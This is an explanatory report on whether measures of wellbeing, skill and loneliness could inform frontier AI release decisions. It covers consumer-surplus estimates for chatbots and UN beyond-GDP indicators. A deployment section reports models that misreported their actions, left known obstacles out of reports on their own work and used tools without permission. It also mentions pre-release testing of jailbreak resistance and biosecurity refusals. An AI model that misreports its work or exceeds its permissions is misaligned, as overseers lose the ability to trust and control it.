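# Using Measures of Wellbeing, Skill and Social Connection in Decisions to Deploy Frontier AI Models

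## What is decided when a frontier model is released, and on what evidence

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are well-known examples, and most people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, limits the term in *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* to models that go significantly beyond the current state of the art.

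Before a company releases a frontier model, its staff test what the model can do and how dangerous it could be. They look mostly for severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon or attacks on computer systems. Many of a chatbot's effects on people are less dramatic. After months of use, someone may feel better or worse, have learned to write or stopped practising, and see more of their friends or fewer. Whether companies and governments could weigh such effects in release decisions depends partly on how they make those decisions now.

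### The decision and who makes it

A deployment decision is the choice to release a model, delay it, restrict it, release it in stages or withdraw it. The company that built the model usually makes this choice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Most of the people who can block a release are therefore also responsible for the company's revenue.

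Governments have some influence over releases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government asked the company to begin that release with a small group of trusted partners, and the company did so. (A system card is the safety report a company publishes with a model.) OpenAI (2026) has published a Frontier Governance Framework, which compares its practices with new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

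OpenAI used several of these options with one model, GPT-6 Astra. In early August 2026 it said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the unreleased model. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. In a statement carried by Fortune (2026), a company spokesperson attributed the weeks of delay that followed to extra time spent on safety and to a general pause after OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 in a staged rollout. A limited set of organisations had access first and paying ChatGPT users followed within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

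Restrictions can also depend on who the user is. OpenAI trains its models to refuse romantic roleplay with anyone it believes to be under 18, while adults face looser rules. Withdrawal is the rarest choice, but in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, change the rules and switch it off. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download and run a copy. Partnership on AI notes that the original developer then has no effective way to shut down the systems that others build. This difference matters because evidence about how a model affects people arrives slowly. A company that hosts its model can keep gathering that evidence after release, but one that publishes the weights has to gather it beforehand.

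### The evidence companies use now

Much of the evidence comes from capability tests, which measure what a model can do in areas where ability is dangerous. OpenAI compares the results with two thresholds, High and Critical. It commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

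A model that crosses either threshold can still be released. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it, with stronger protections, and explained why in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Crossing the threshold changed what the company had to do before release, but deciding whether it had done enough still required judgement.

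Other tests concern alignment, which is how far a model does what people want. Some are blocking evaluations, which stop or delay a release if the model fails them. OpenAI introduced new blocking evaluations for GPT-6 Astra that applied even before its own staff could use the model widely, and followed them with a period of restricted internal use. It also replayed more than 54,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and looked for misbehaviour. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

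Outside experts check some of this work, and their findings can change the product. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, received early access to a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on October 26, 2026. Its testers switched off the separate filters that normally screen conversations and found that an early version of the model rarely refused requests to help evade screening. After they reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request, and it released the model on November 17 (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

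Companies also run small trials with live users, often A/B tests, in which a random fraction of users receives the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Limited previews and use by employees serve a similar purpose but are less rigorous. These trials come closest to evidence about people, but they tend to measure whether users like a product and come back to it, which people can do even when it leaves them worse off.

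The release process takes some account of wellbeing. In October 2025 OpenAI published new tests for emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on or attachment to an AI system) and for how its default model responds to users in mental distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped with an update that cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. When GPT-6 Astra was released, emotional reliance was one of six categories in a set of tests for users under 18, and the model scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six.

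These scores measure the model's replies. OpenAI built the under-18 tests from unusually hard cases, and cautions against reading the results as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in normal use. The results also do not measure whether any teenager became dependent on the model or stopped being dependent on it, and the tests could improve every year without anyone finding that out.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

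On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a new model on safety grounds. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

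Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, concluded that the model was not reliable enough to release, for two reasons. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", meaning that it would continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) gives the same two reasons.

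So a company will sometimes forgo a more capable product because of how the model behaves, not only because it has a dangerous ability. Part of Jain's complaint was that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than a model customers already had. Shelving it deprived customers of an improvement but left them with a working product. A wellbeing test could use the same comparison. It would only need to show that the new chatbot is no worse for people than the old one, not that it is good for them in an absolute sense.

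But a worse score does not always stop a release. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out seven weeks later, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work, and a similar fault had helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help, had also fallen. OpenAI adjusted the threshold for refusing high-risk requests and released the model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with reporting the problems plainly but doubts that its safeguards would be enough when it mattered most. Someone has to judge whether a fix makes up for a bad result, and the same would be true of a bad result on loneliness.

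A smaller decision, more closely related to wellbeing, came in March 2026, when OpenAI indefinitely halted "adult mode", a plan for a sexually explicit chatbot. The company wanted long-term research on how intimate conversations with AI affect users and society, and hard data were lacking, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. This is weaker support than it may seem, because adult mode was a product feature and not a new frontier model. OpenAI was also shelving other side projects around that time, so commercial focus may also have played a part. The lack of evidence counted against the release, although no study had found harm.

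### Wellbeing, skill and social connection

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for them. It includes how they feel from day to day and how they judge their life as a whole.

Skill is what a person can do. When someone uses AI, the important part is what they can do without it, since a good essay written with a chatbot may be little evidence of the writer's own skill.

Social connection is the extent and quality of a person's relationships with other people. Loneliness, the feeling of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants, is the best-known symptom of poor social connection, though people can be alone without being lonely.

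Wellbeing, skill and social connection can move in different directions, so measuring only mood can make a loss of skill or connection look like a success. A student may enjoy working with a chatbot but learn less. A widower may feel better each evening after talking to one but gradually stop calling his brother.

### Behaviour tests, user studies and population indicators

Suppose a company plans to replace its chatbot with one that is warmer in tone and remembers earlier conversations. Some staff worry that people will turn to it instead of their friends.

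A developer could start with a behaviour test, which scores what a model says or does, often with simulated users. For example, a second AI model might play a lonely person who mentions, across twenty conversations, that they have begun cancelling plans to stay in and chat. Graders score whether the chatbot encourages the person to keep the plans or welcomes the extra time chatting. The developer can run thousands of these exchanges in a day, before any customer has seen the product. No real person takes part, so the results describe only the chatbot's behaviour.

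A user study measures what happens to the people who use a model. The company might recruit 2,000 volunteers, randomly give half of them the new chatbot and half the old one, and ask everyone after eight weeks how lonely they feel and how much time they spend with friends. This takes months and costs far more than a behaviour test. The results could also contradict those of the behaviour test. A chatbot that always recommends calling a friend may still be so pleasant to talk to that users don't make the call.

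A population indicator is a statistic about a whole country or group, such as the share of adults who say in a national survey that they often feel lonely. The company or a government could compare that share in the year before the release and the year after. This would include people who never use the chatbot but whose friends do, whom a study of users would miss. However, any change in the share could also reflect other things that affected loneliness during that time.

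### What the evidence would have to show

Suppose the user study finds that people with the new chatbot end up lonelier than people with the old one. To change its deployment decision on that basis, the company would need to know that the chatbot caused the difference, and that the difference is large enough to matter by a standard it had set before seeing the results. It would also need to know that one of its options would help. If the harm falls mainly on teenagers, an age restriction may do more good than a delay for everyone. Holding back the new chatbot would not protect users if they would simply move to a rival's that is just as bad for them.

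The result would also have to arrive in time to inform the release decision. SecureBio had 22 days between its first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and the public release. An eight-week study that began on the day it got access would have ended about five weeks after the release. Evidence about people will therefore often have to come from an earlier model, from the first stage of a rollout, or from the period after release, when the company can still restrict or withdraw the model.

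One reason to try using measures of wellbeing, skill and social connection in release decisions is that present tests are likely to miss small, widespread harms. A slight loss of skill or friendship would never cross a threshold designed for cyberattacks and biological weapons, yet across millions of users it could add up to a great deal. Companies already score emotional reliance before release, so considering such effects would not be new to them, but they don't know whether the scores predict anything about users' lives. They could find out during staged rollouts by comparing people who have the model with people who are still waiting for it. The findings could also favour release. If a new model makes people less lonely or better at mathematics, delaying it withholds those benefits, which a list of dangers would not show.

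There are also serious doubts about using these measures in release decisions. Effects on friendship and skill may take years to appear, long after the model has been replaced. People disagree about what a good life contains, and many adults would object to a company withholding a product for the sake of their social lives. A company that picks its own measures can pick ones it does well on. Competition also makes it harder for a company to delay a release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work over safety concerns in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were solid enough for it not to slow down. If the leading companies respond differently to critical hacking abilities, it is hard to see why one of them would wait for a survey about loneliness while its rivals went ahead.

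## Putting a money value on AI's benefits, and where that value misleads

To decide whether a delay is worthwhile, a company or government needs an estimate of the benefits users would miss. Economists have worked on such estimates for decades and usually express them in money.

### Why a free chatbot barely shows up in GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year, measured by their prices. When a bakery sells a loaf for $4, GDP rises by $4, but a chatbot's free explanation of a tenancy agreement adds nothing, even if the tenant would have paid $50 for it.

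Most people who use AI chatbots do not pay for them. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,908 US users in March 2026 and found that only a quarter had a paid subscription.

GDP can even fall when people are better off. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the smartphone camera. At first, a digital camera costs $200 and a basic phone $300. A year later, a phone with a built-in camera also costs $300, so shoppers who used to buy both devices buy only the phone. They can still take photographs and have saved $200 each, but GDP is $200 lower per shopper. Statisticians can correct for this by treating the improvement in the phone as a price cut. The United States began doing so for phones in 2018, but many countries still do not. A chatbot that replaces a paid translator could lower GDP in the same way.

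GDP already includes the advertising that pays for many free services, though Wikipedia has none. But advertisers pay for the number of people who see an advert, not for how much those people benefit from the page around it.

### Consumer surplus

A better starting point is a person's willingness to pay, the most they would pay for a good. Consumer surplus is willingness to pay minus the price. If three people value an AI service at $10, $30 and $200 a month and the price is $20, two of them buy it.

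| | Would pay up to | Surplus at $20 a month | Surplus if free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioner | $10 | $0 (does not buy) | $10 |
| Student | $30 | $10 | $30 |
| Programmer | $200 | $180 | $200 |
| **Total surplus** | | **$190** | **$240** |
| **Added to GDP** | | **$40** | **$0** |

If the company makes the service free, GDP falls by $40 and surplus rises by $50. Of that $50, $40 is money customers used to pay the company, so the company loses what they gain. The other $10 is a gain for society as a whole, because the pensioner can now use the service.

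When people already have a good, researchers usually ask about their willingness to accept instead, which is the smallest payment they would take to give it up. The programmer in the example would want $180 to go without the service for a month, not $200, because giving it up also saves the $20 fee. Nguyen points out in *What is generative AI worth?* that willingness to accept therefore already equals consumer surplus, without subtracting the price.

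People tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The gap can be very large for free digital goods, partly because people who have never paid for something may name a low price in protest at being asked to pay. A researcher can therefore get a much higher value for a chatbot by asking how much money people would accept to give it up than by asking how much they would pay for it.

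### Measuring surplus with choice experiments

In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked each person in a representative sample of US Facebook users whether they would rather keep Facebook or give it up for a month for a sum of money. The sum varied from person to person, between $1 and $1,000. To give people a reason to answer honestly, the researchers promised to carry out the choice of one respondent in every 200, and to check that anyone who took the money stayed off Facebook. In 2016 the median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month. A year later the figure was about $38, but the samples were too small to show whether the value had really fallen.

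The same researchers also asked people about giving up whole categories of product, this time without real payments. In 2017, the median respondent wanted $17,530 to give up all search engines for a year, $8,414 for email and $322 for social media. These amounts depend heavily on what alternatives people would still have. Losing all search engines could make some people's jobs impossible, while losing just one would be a nuisance because they could switch to another.

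The results also vary widely between groups. Students in a European laboratory wanted a median of €536 to give up WhatsApp for one month, while Americans wanted only $155 to give up all messaging apps for a year. Europeans may rely on WhatsApp far more, and students are not typical of the wider population, but a gap this large is a good reason not to take any one figure too literally.

GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) adds values of this kind to national accounts. In its simplest version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues valued Facebook in 2017 at $506 a year for each of 202 million US users, or $102 billion in all, and added that to the year's GDP. They added nothing for 2003 because Facebook did not exist at the start of that year. Including Facebook raised measured growth between 2003 and 2017 from 28.82 to 29.50 per cent, or by about 0.05 percentage points a year.

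A second version gives 0.11 points. It compares Facebook's value in 2017 with its reservation price in 2003, the price at which nobody would have wanted it. That price is hard to estimate. The researchers put Facebook's contribution to welfare over the period at $231 billion when they left out responses to the lowest and highest offers, and at more than $1 trillion when they included them.

### The estimates for generative AI

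In a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, Collis and Brynjolfsson used the method to estimate that Americans gained $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, as quoted in *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned about $7 billion in US revenue from generative AI that year. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) gives the surplus calculation as 82 million users times an average valuation of $98 a month times 12 months. The surplus is about a third of one per cent of US GDP.

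Newer surveys give higher totals. The researchers asked people whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for one month, for a sum that varied between $1 and $500. They then fitted a curve to the answers, in which the probability that a user accepts an offer of p dollars is

Pr(accept) = Λ(α + β ln p)

Here Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and α and β are estimated from the data. The median valuation is the offer that half of users would accept, which equals exp(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve of refusals from $0 to $500, the highest offer.

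By this method, the mean valuation rose from $98 a month in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Over the same period, the estimated number of users grew from 99 million to 115 million, and total surplus rose from $116 billion to $172 billion a year. Nguyen puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026. All of the growth since March came from new users, while the mean valuation fell slightly.

The total depends heavily on a minority of respondents. The median user in March 2026 wanted about $11 a month to give up AI. If everyone had valued it at that amount, the total would have been about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. About 12 per cent of respondents refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for roughly $60 of the $124.50 average. Some of them may need AI for their work and would have refused $1,000 as well, in which case the estimate is too low. But the offer was hypothetical,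 and others may have refused $500 that they would accept if it were real.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also say that theirs is not a full welfare analysis. They leave out producers' profits, as well as side effects such as digital addiction, the loss or gain of expertise, and changes in the pace of scientific discovery. Those omissions are reasonable for most economic purposes, but some of the omitted items are the ones that matter most for a decision about wellbeing and skill.

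### A broader measure of welfare

Could economists simply put more into the measure? Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, did this for whole countries. They imagine someone who is about to live a life as a random person in, say, France, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor or how long they will live. They then ask what fraction of US consumption would make a random life in the United States equally attractive. They call this fraction λ. If one ignores economic growth and treats all years of life alike, then

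log λ = [(e − e₀) / e₀] × u + (log c − log c₀) + (v(ℓ) − v(ℓ₀)) − ½(σ² − σ₀²)

where the subscript 0 marks the United States.

The first term multiplies the proportional difference in life expectancy, e, by u, the value of a year of life in the country in question. Here u = ū + log c + v(ℓ) − ½σ², where the constant ū sets how much being alive is worth in itself. The next term compares the logarithms of average consumption, c, so an extra $1,000 matters more in a poor country than in a rich one. The function v gives the value of ℓ, which is leisure plus time spent on work in the home. The last term lowers welfare where consumption is unequal, as measured by σ², the variance of log consumption.

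France shows how much these terms can matter. In 2005 its consumption per person was 60 per cent of the US level. But the French lived about three years longer than Americans, worked 535 hours a year per person compared with 877, and had a more equal distribution of consumption. Each of these advantages added roughly ten percentage points, bringing French welfare to 92 per cent of the US level.

If AI tools helped people live longer or work fewer hours, λ would rise. But an extra hour of leisure counts the same whether a person spends it with friends or with a chatbot. The formula omits loneliness, and it includes skill only through what people can afford to consume. Jones and Klenow also do not try to measure illness, and they apply one set of preferences to every country. In *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”*, Jones and Klenow (2016) add that the measure is not good at capturing transitions,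 and the spread of a new technology is a transition.

Even so, the formula is a useful template for anyone who wants to combine different effects in one number, because it makes every trade-off explicit. To add loneliness, someone would have to state how much consumption a less lonely year is worth. A dashboard like the one developed for the United Nations reports each indicator separately and so avoids that step, but its readers then have to make the trade-off in their heads.

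### Do people's choices show what is good for them?

Using consumer surplus to measure benefit assumes that people's choices reveal what makes them better off. If a user refuses $50 to give up a chatbot for a month, economists infer that a month's access is worth at least $50 to them. Economists have been able to test this assumption on social media, which can have a high consumer surplus even while its users report feeling worse.

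Hunt Allcott and three other economists ran the best-known test, a deactivation experiment published in 2020. They paid a randomly chosen group of US Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, and compared them with users who kept their accounts. Those who left spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone, and they knew less about the news. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that their score on an index of subjective wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations (SD), which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In a later experiment, a further five weeks off Facebook or Instagram raised a related index by about 0.05 SD.

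These effects are small, but they are in the opposite direction from what the money value suggests. Facebook users demand money to leave, yet on average they report feeling slightly better once they have left.

One explanation is poor self-control. Allcott and colleagues tested it in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered some of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still spending 12 fewer minutes a day than the control group, which suggests that social media is habit-forming.

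Another randomly chosen group received a tool for setting their own daily time limits. Nobody had to use it, but 89 per cent did, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. So the same person may open Instagram repeatedly in an evening and also pay to have it blocked, and those two choices can't both reveal what is best for that person.

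Using an economic model fitted to these results, the researchers estimate that people would use social media 31 per cent less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. The estimated loss from these problems is $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year across 254 million American users. But people can use social media more than they intend to and still benefit from it overall. Estimates of consumer surplus for a single platform run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in the United States.

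The experiment has limits as evidence about AI beyond the difference in product. It took place during the first year of the pandemic, the participants had responded to Facebook advertisements, and none was under 18. Self-control problems also varied widely, accounting for less than ten minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

Self-control problems probably distort company data on how often users return more than they distort choice experiments. People decide to open an app in the moment, when temptation is strongest. The generative AI surveys asked people about giving up AI from the following morning, which gives them some distance from that temptation, but not complete distance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, found that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their own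 self-control problems. Someone who doesn't expect to become dependent on a chatbot will not take that dependence into account when they put a price on the chatbot.

### Products people use but wish did not exist

A money value can also mislead when people use a product because others do. A student may join TikTok mainly because everyone else on campus is there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) that the standard measure of surplus is wrong in such cases because it assumes everyone else will keep using the product.

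More than 1,000 US college students took part in experiments on TikTok and Instagram with real stakes. According to the Hamilton Project, a policy programme at the Brookings Institution, students would pay an average of $55 for four weeks of access to TikTok, or $39 if fewer other students on campus were using it. By the usual method, then, TikTok is worth a good deal to them.

The researchers then asked how much money users would need to accept TikTok being switched off for everyone on their campus, themselves included. On average, users would instead have paid $24 for the shutdown, and the figure rose to $43 when the researchers included students who did not use TikTok.

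A student can value TikTok at $55 and still pay to be rid of it because the two amounts rest on different comparisons. The $55 compares having TikTok with being left out while everyone else has it, and the $24 compares having it with a campus where nobody does. For these students, the worst outcome is being the only one without the app, so they will pay to avoid that even if they would prefer that nobody had it. When Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked students why they used something they wished everyone would lose, the most common answer was fear of missing out. In *Product market traps in social media*, they call this situation a product market trap.

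The substitutes people turn to when they leave a product also depend on whether other users leave too. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a follow-up experiment on a proposed US ban on TikTok (*Measuring Markets for Network Goods*) and found that people valued other social apps much more highly when all users left TikTok at once than when only one person did. A trial that takes a product away from scattered individuals may therefore poorly predict what would happen if a company withdrew it from everyone.

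AI may sometimes be a trap of this kind. A student might prefer that nobody in the class used a chatbot for essays, but feel foolish writing alone while the others hand in polished work. An employee might feel the same about reports. But a chatbot is useful even to someone who is the only person in town using it, which is much less true of TikTok. The generative AI surveys asked people only about giving up their own access, so the $183 billion could include some money that people would pay just to keep up with others. A survey that asked the same students or employees about switching AI off for everyone around them would help to show how much.

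### The case against relying on stated wellbeing

Economists who prefer surplus can fairly reply that answers to questions about happiness, like choices, are an imperfect guide to welfare. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe measures of subjective wellbeing and life satisfaction as still "very imprecise". They also cite a survey in which leading macroeconomists were far from agreeing on how to measure wellbeing reliably enough for policy.

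The social media experiments partly support this complaint. Paying people to cut their use raised the overall wellbeing index by 0.09 SD in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment, but the gain came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. The effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant. Nor was the 0.04 SD rise in the index from the limit-setting tool. Participants also knew they had cut down, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

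A deeper objection is that people want things other than feeling good. The users who left Facebook in 2018 were a little happier but knew less about the news, and it is reasonable to prefer being informed to being cheerful. Someone who uses a chatbot to fill in a tax return may avoid three hours of unpleasant work in April and still report the same life satisfaction in May.

These are good reasons not to replace surplus with a happiness survey, but they do not show that choices always reveal welfare. In both the time-limit study and the TikTok experiment, people made choices that conflicted with their other choices, and neither result depends on how anyone answers a question about happiness.

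### What surplus can tell a release decision

The headline totals are the wrong measure for a company deciding whether to release a new model. They estimate how much Americans would have to be paid to give up all AI tools, and few releases put anything close to that much value at stake. If OpenAI delays a model by three months, its customers still have the previous one, and they can also use Claude or Gemini.

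The relevant value for the decision is how much more the new model is worth to people than what they would otherwise use. Suppose 20 million people would each value it at $2 a month more than the old one. A three-month delay would then cost them $120 million. Three months of all generative AI, at $183 billion a year, would be worth about $46 billion. A company that used the larger figure to argue against a short delay would overstate the cost by a factor of almost 400.

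Some evidence suggests that the added value is small for a typical user. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference between the valuations of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude users, and people who used several tools did not value AI significantly more than people who used one. They suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average user. The added value might be larger for a programmer or a scientist. It might also be larger for people who never use the model but would benefit from a discovery someone made with it, and a survey of users would leave these people out.

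Measuring the added value directly looks feasible. In the GDP-B work, researchers in a Dutch university laboratory used a lottery with real stakes to put a price on a single feature, the smartphone camera. During a staged rollout, a developer could similarly let people try the new model for a few weeks, offer them various sums to go back to the old one for a month, and carry out a random share of their choices. Unlike the Facebook researchers, the developer could easily check that people kept to the agreement, because it controls which model they see. The test would not suit a company that publishes a model's weights, since anyone who accepted the money could still download the new model.

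The same method could put a price on some harms. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song distinguish features people would choose in advance to keep from features they use in the moment but would rather not have. A company that adds long-term memory or a warmer voice to its chatbot could ask users a week ahead whether they want the feature on. If many would pay to have it off, time spent with the chatbot is poor evidence that the feature benefits them.

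Other harms will not show up in the prices users name, because users don't notice them. A student, for example, may not notice that they are slowly losing the ability to write. If a user study finds such a loss, someone still has to decide whether it outweighs the $120 million. One way is to convert both into WELLBYs (one WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year), but this raises the same doubts about stated wellbeing.

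Surplus is probably least reliable for the people a wellbeing assessment is most meant to protect. A lonely man who depends on a chatbot for company might refuse $500 to give it up for a month. The surveys would count this as a large benefit, just as they would for a programmer who needs the tool for work. The more dependent he became, the larger the benefit would appear. Anyone who runs a choice experiment on a new model should also ask respondents how lonely they are and what they use the model for, and look closely at those who turn down the highest offers.

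## National indicators beyond GDP, and whether they could register a model release

If a lonely man depends on a chatbot, a choice experiment counts his dependence as a benefit to him, while a national survey would at least record that he is lonely. Many governments already publish statistics on loneliness, skills and life satisfaction. If those statistics could show how a model release affects a country, companies and regulators would need to gather little new evidence.

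### From Kuznets to official wellbeing statistics

Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income" (Graham and Lustig, 2026, *Beyond GDP: Measuring What Matters to Shape Policy*).

Economists first tried to build a better single measure than GDP. Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari (2026) trace these efforts back to the Measure of Economic Welfare, which William Nordhaus and James Tobin published in the 1970s. The best-known successor is the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The UN Development Programme launched it in 1990.

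In 2009 a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi urged statisticians to "shift emphasis from measuring economic production to measuring people's well-being". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, took up the idea. Since 2011 its *How's Life?* reports have covered subjective wellbeing, knowledge and skills, and social connections under separate headings, alongside income, health and housing.

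Some governments have built their own measures of wellbeing. Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked people to rate their life satisfaction since 2011, and the UK now tracks 59 wellbeing indicators, according to the United Nations (2026). New Zealand's Treasury developed a Living Standards Framework. The version used for the country's first wellbeing budgets had 12 domains of current wellbeing, plus the stocks of wealth on which future wellbeing depends.

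### The UN's 31 indicators

In 2024 the UN's member states asked for a short list of indicators that any country could use alongside GDP. Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a group of experts the following year, with the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig as co-chairs and Stiglitz among the members. Their report, the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026), came out in May 2026. It contains a dashboard of 31 indicators in four components:

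- **Foundational principles** (5 indicators): peace, human rights and respect for the planet, with measures such as conflict deaths and greenhouse gas emissions.
- **Current wellbeing** (14): household income, healthy life expectancy, homicide, air quality, life satisfaction, loneliness and others.
- **Equity and inclusion** (6): among them the Gini index of income inequality and women's hourly earnings as a proportion of men's.
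- **Sustainability and resilience** (6): whether a country is building up or running down its equipment, people, trust, institutions and natural resources.

Nearly half of the 31 indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015, so the data already exist in many countries. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 to its own statistics.

Four of these indicators relate most directly to wellbeing, skill and social connection. Two rely on the World Poll run by Gallup, a US polling company.

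| Subject | Exact wording | Data source | Coverage in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | "Life satisfaction based on the Cantril ladder" | Gallup World Poll | More than 140 countries, yearly |
| Loneliness | "Proportion of people saying they felt loneliness 'a lot of the day yesterday'" | Gallup World Poll | More than 140 countries, yearly |
| Technological skills | "Proportion of youth and adults with information and communications technology skills" | International Telecommunication Union | About half of countries |
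| Trust | "Share of people who say most people can be trusted" | World Values Survey | 56 per cent of countries, latest data from 2022 |

People answering the Cantril ladder question imagine a ladder with steps from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and say which step they are on.

None of the four indicators was designed with chatbots in mind. The skills indicator is the least suited to them because it measures people's ability to use digital technology. Someone who now writes only with a chatbot's help may have excellent digital skills, so the indicator could rise while the ability to write declines. The expert group wants statisticians to review the indicator regularly so it keeps up with the skills people will need. Another indicator covers children's reading and mathematics, which are closer to the skills AI might erode, but it leaves out adults.

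The trust data from 2022 predate nearly all use of AI chatbots, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30 of that year.

The group weighs AI's promise of faster productivity growth against the prospect of mass unemployment and new weapons, and concludes that judging AI's merit to society "by its contribution to GDP alone would be myopic". It also expects that much of the value of free digital services will stay outside headline GDP, even after countries adopt the 2025 revision of the international accounting rules. But its dashboard has no indicator of AI use, because the group deliberately included only outcomes and left out what it calls enablers, such as technology. The dashboard could show that loneliness had risen in a country, but not whether people there use chatbots.

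Member states have yet to adopt any of this. They broadly welcomed the report in May, and more than 160 governments, organisations and others sent comments over the summer. Bizikova and colleagues had expected the General Assembly to act in September. Instead, talks resumed in November, led by Spain and Malaysia, with a plan for further consultations and then negotiations on a resolution. Governments still disagree about whether the framework should have no headline numbers, a few, or a single index.

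### One number or many

The best argument for a dashboard over a single index is that gains and losses can cancel out in an index. Suppose that over five years AI raises household incomes by 3 per cent, while the share of adults who are lonely rises from 20 to 25 per cent. A dashboard would show both changes, and a health minister could start work on loneliness without first settling how much extra income would make up for it. A single index might show no change, so nobody would have a reason to look further.

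Nobody can tell from a dashboard of indicators whether the country is better off overall. The government can point to incomes, the opposition can point to loneliness, and newspapers can keep reporting GDP because it is a single, familiar number. Researchers at United Nations University argue that scattered indicators become "secondary priorities which fail to steer decision-making". Bizikova warns that a long dashboard may be useful only to a small group of officials and enthusiasts.

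The expert group sketched an index that would start with household disposable income per person and adjust it for inequality. It would then lower the result for each aspect of life in which a country falls short of a benchmark, such as the median country. If income is $30,000, high inequality might cut the figure by 5 per cent to $28,500, and high loneliness might cut it by another 2 per cent to $27,930.

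The hard part is choosing those percentages. In the AI example, the index would rise by about 1 per cent with a 2 per cent penalty for the extra loneliness, but fall by about 1 per cent with a 4 per cent penalty. Research provides a basis for weighting life expectancy against income, but the group notes that nobody has yet derived such weights for some other aspects of life. Equal weights, as in the Human Development Index, are easy to explain but essentially arbitrary. Experts could choose the weights, but the result would depend on which experts took part. Statisticians could also infer them from how strongly each factor predicts life satisfaction, but this assumes that life satisfaction is the right goal.

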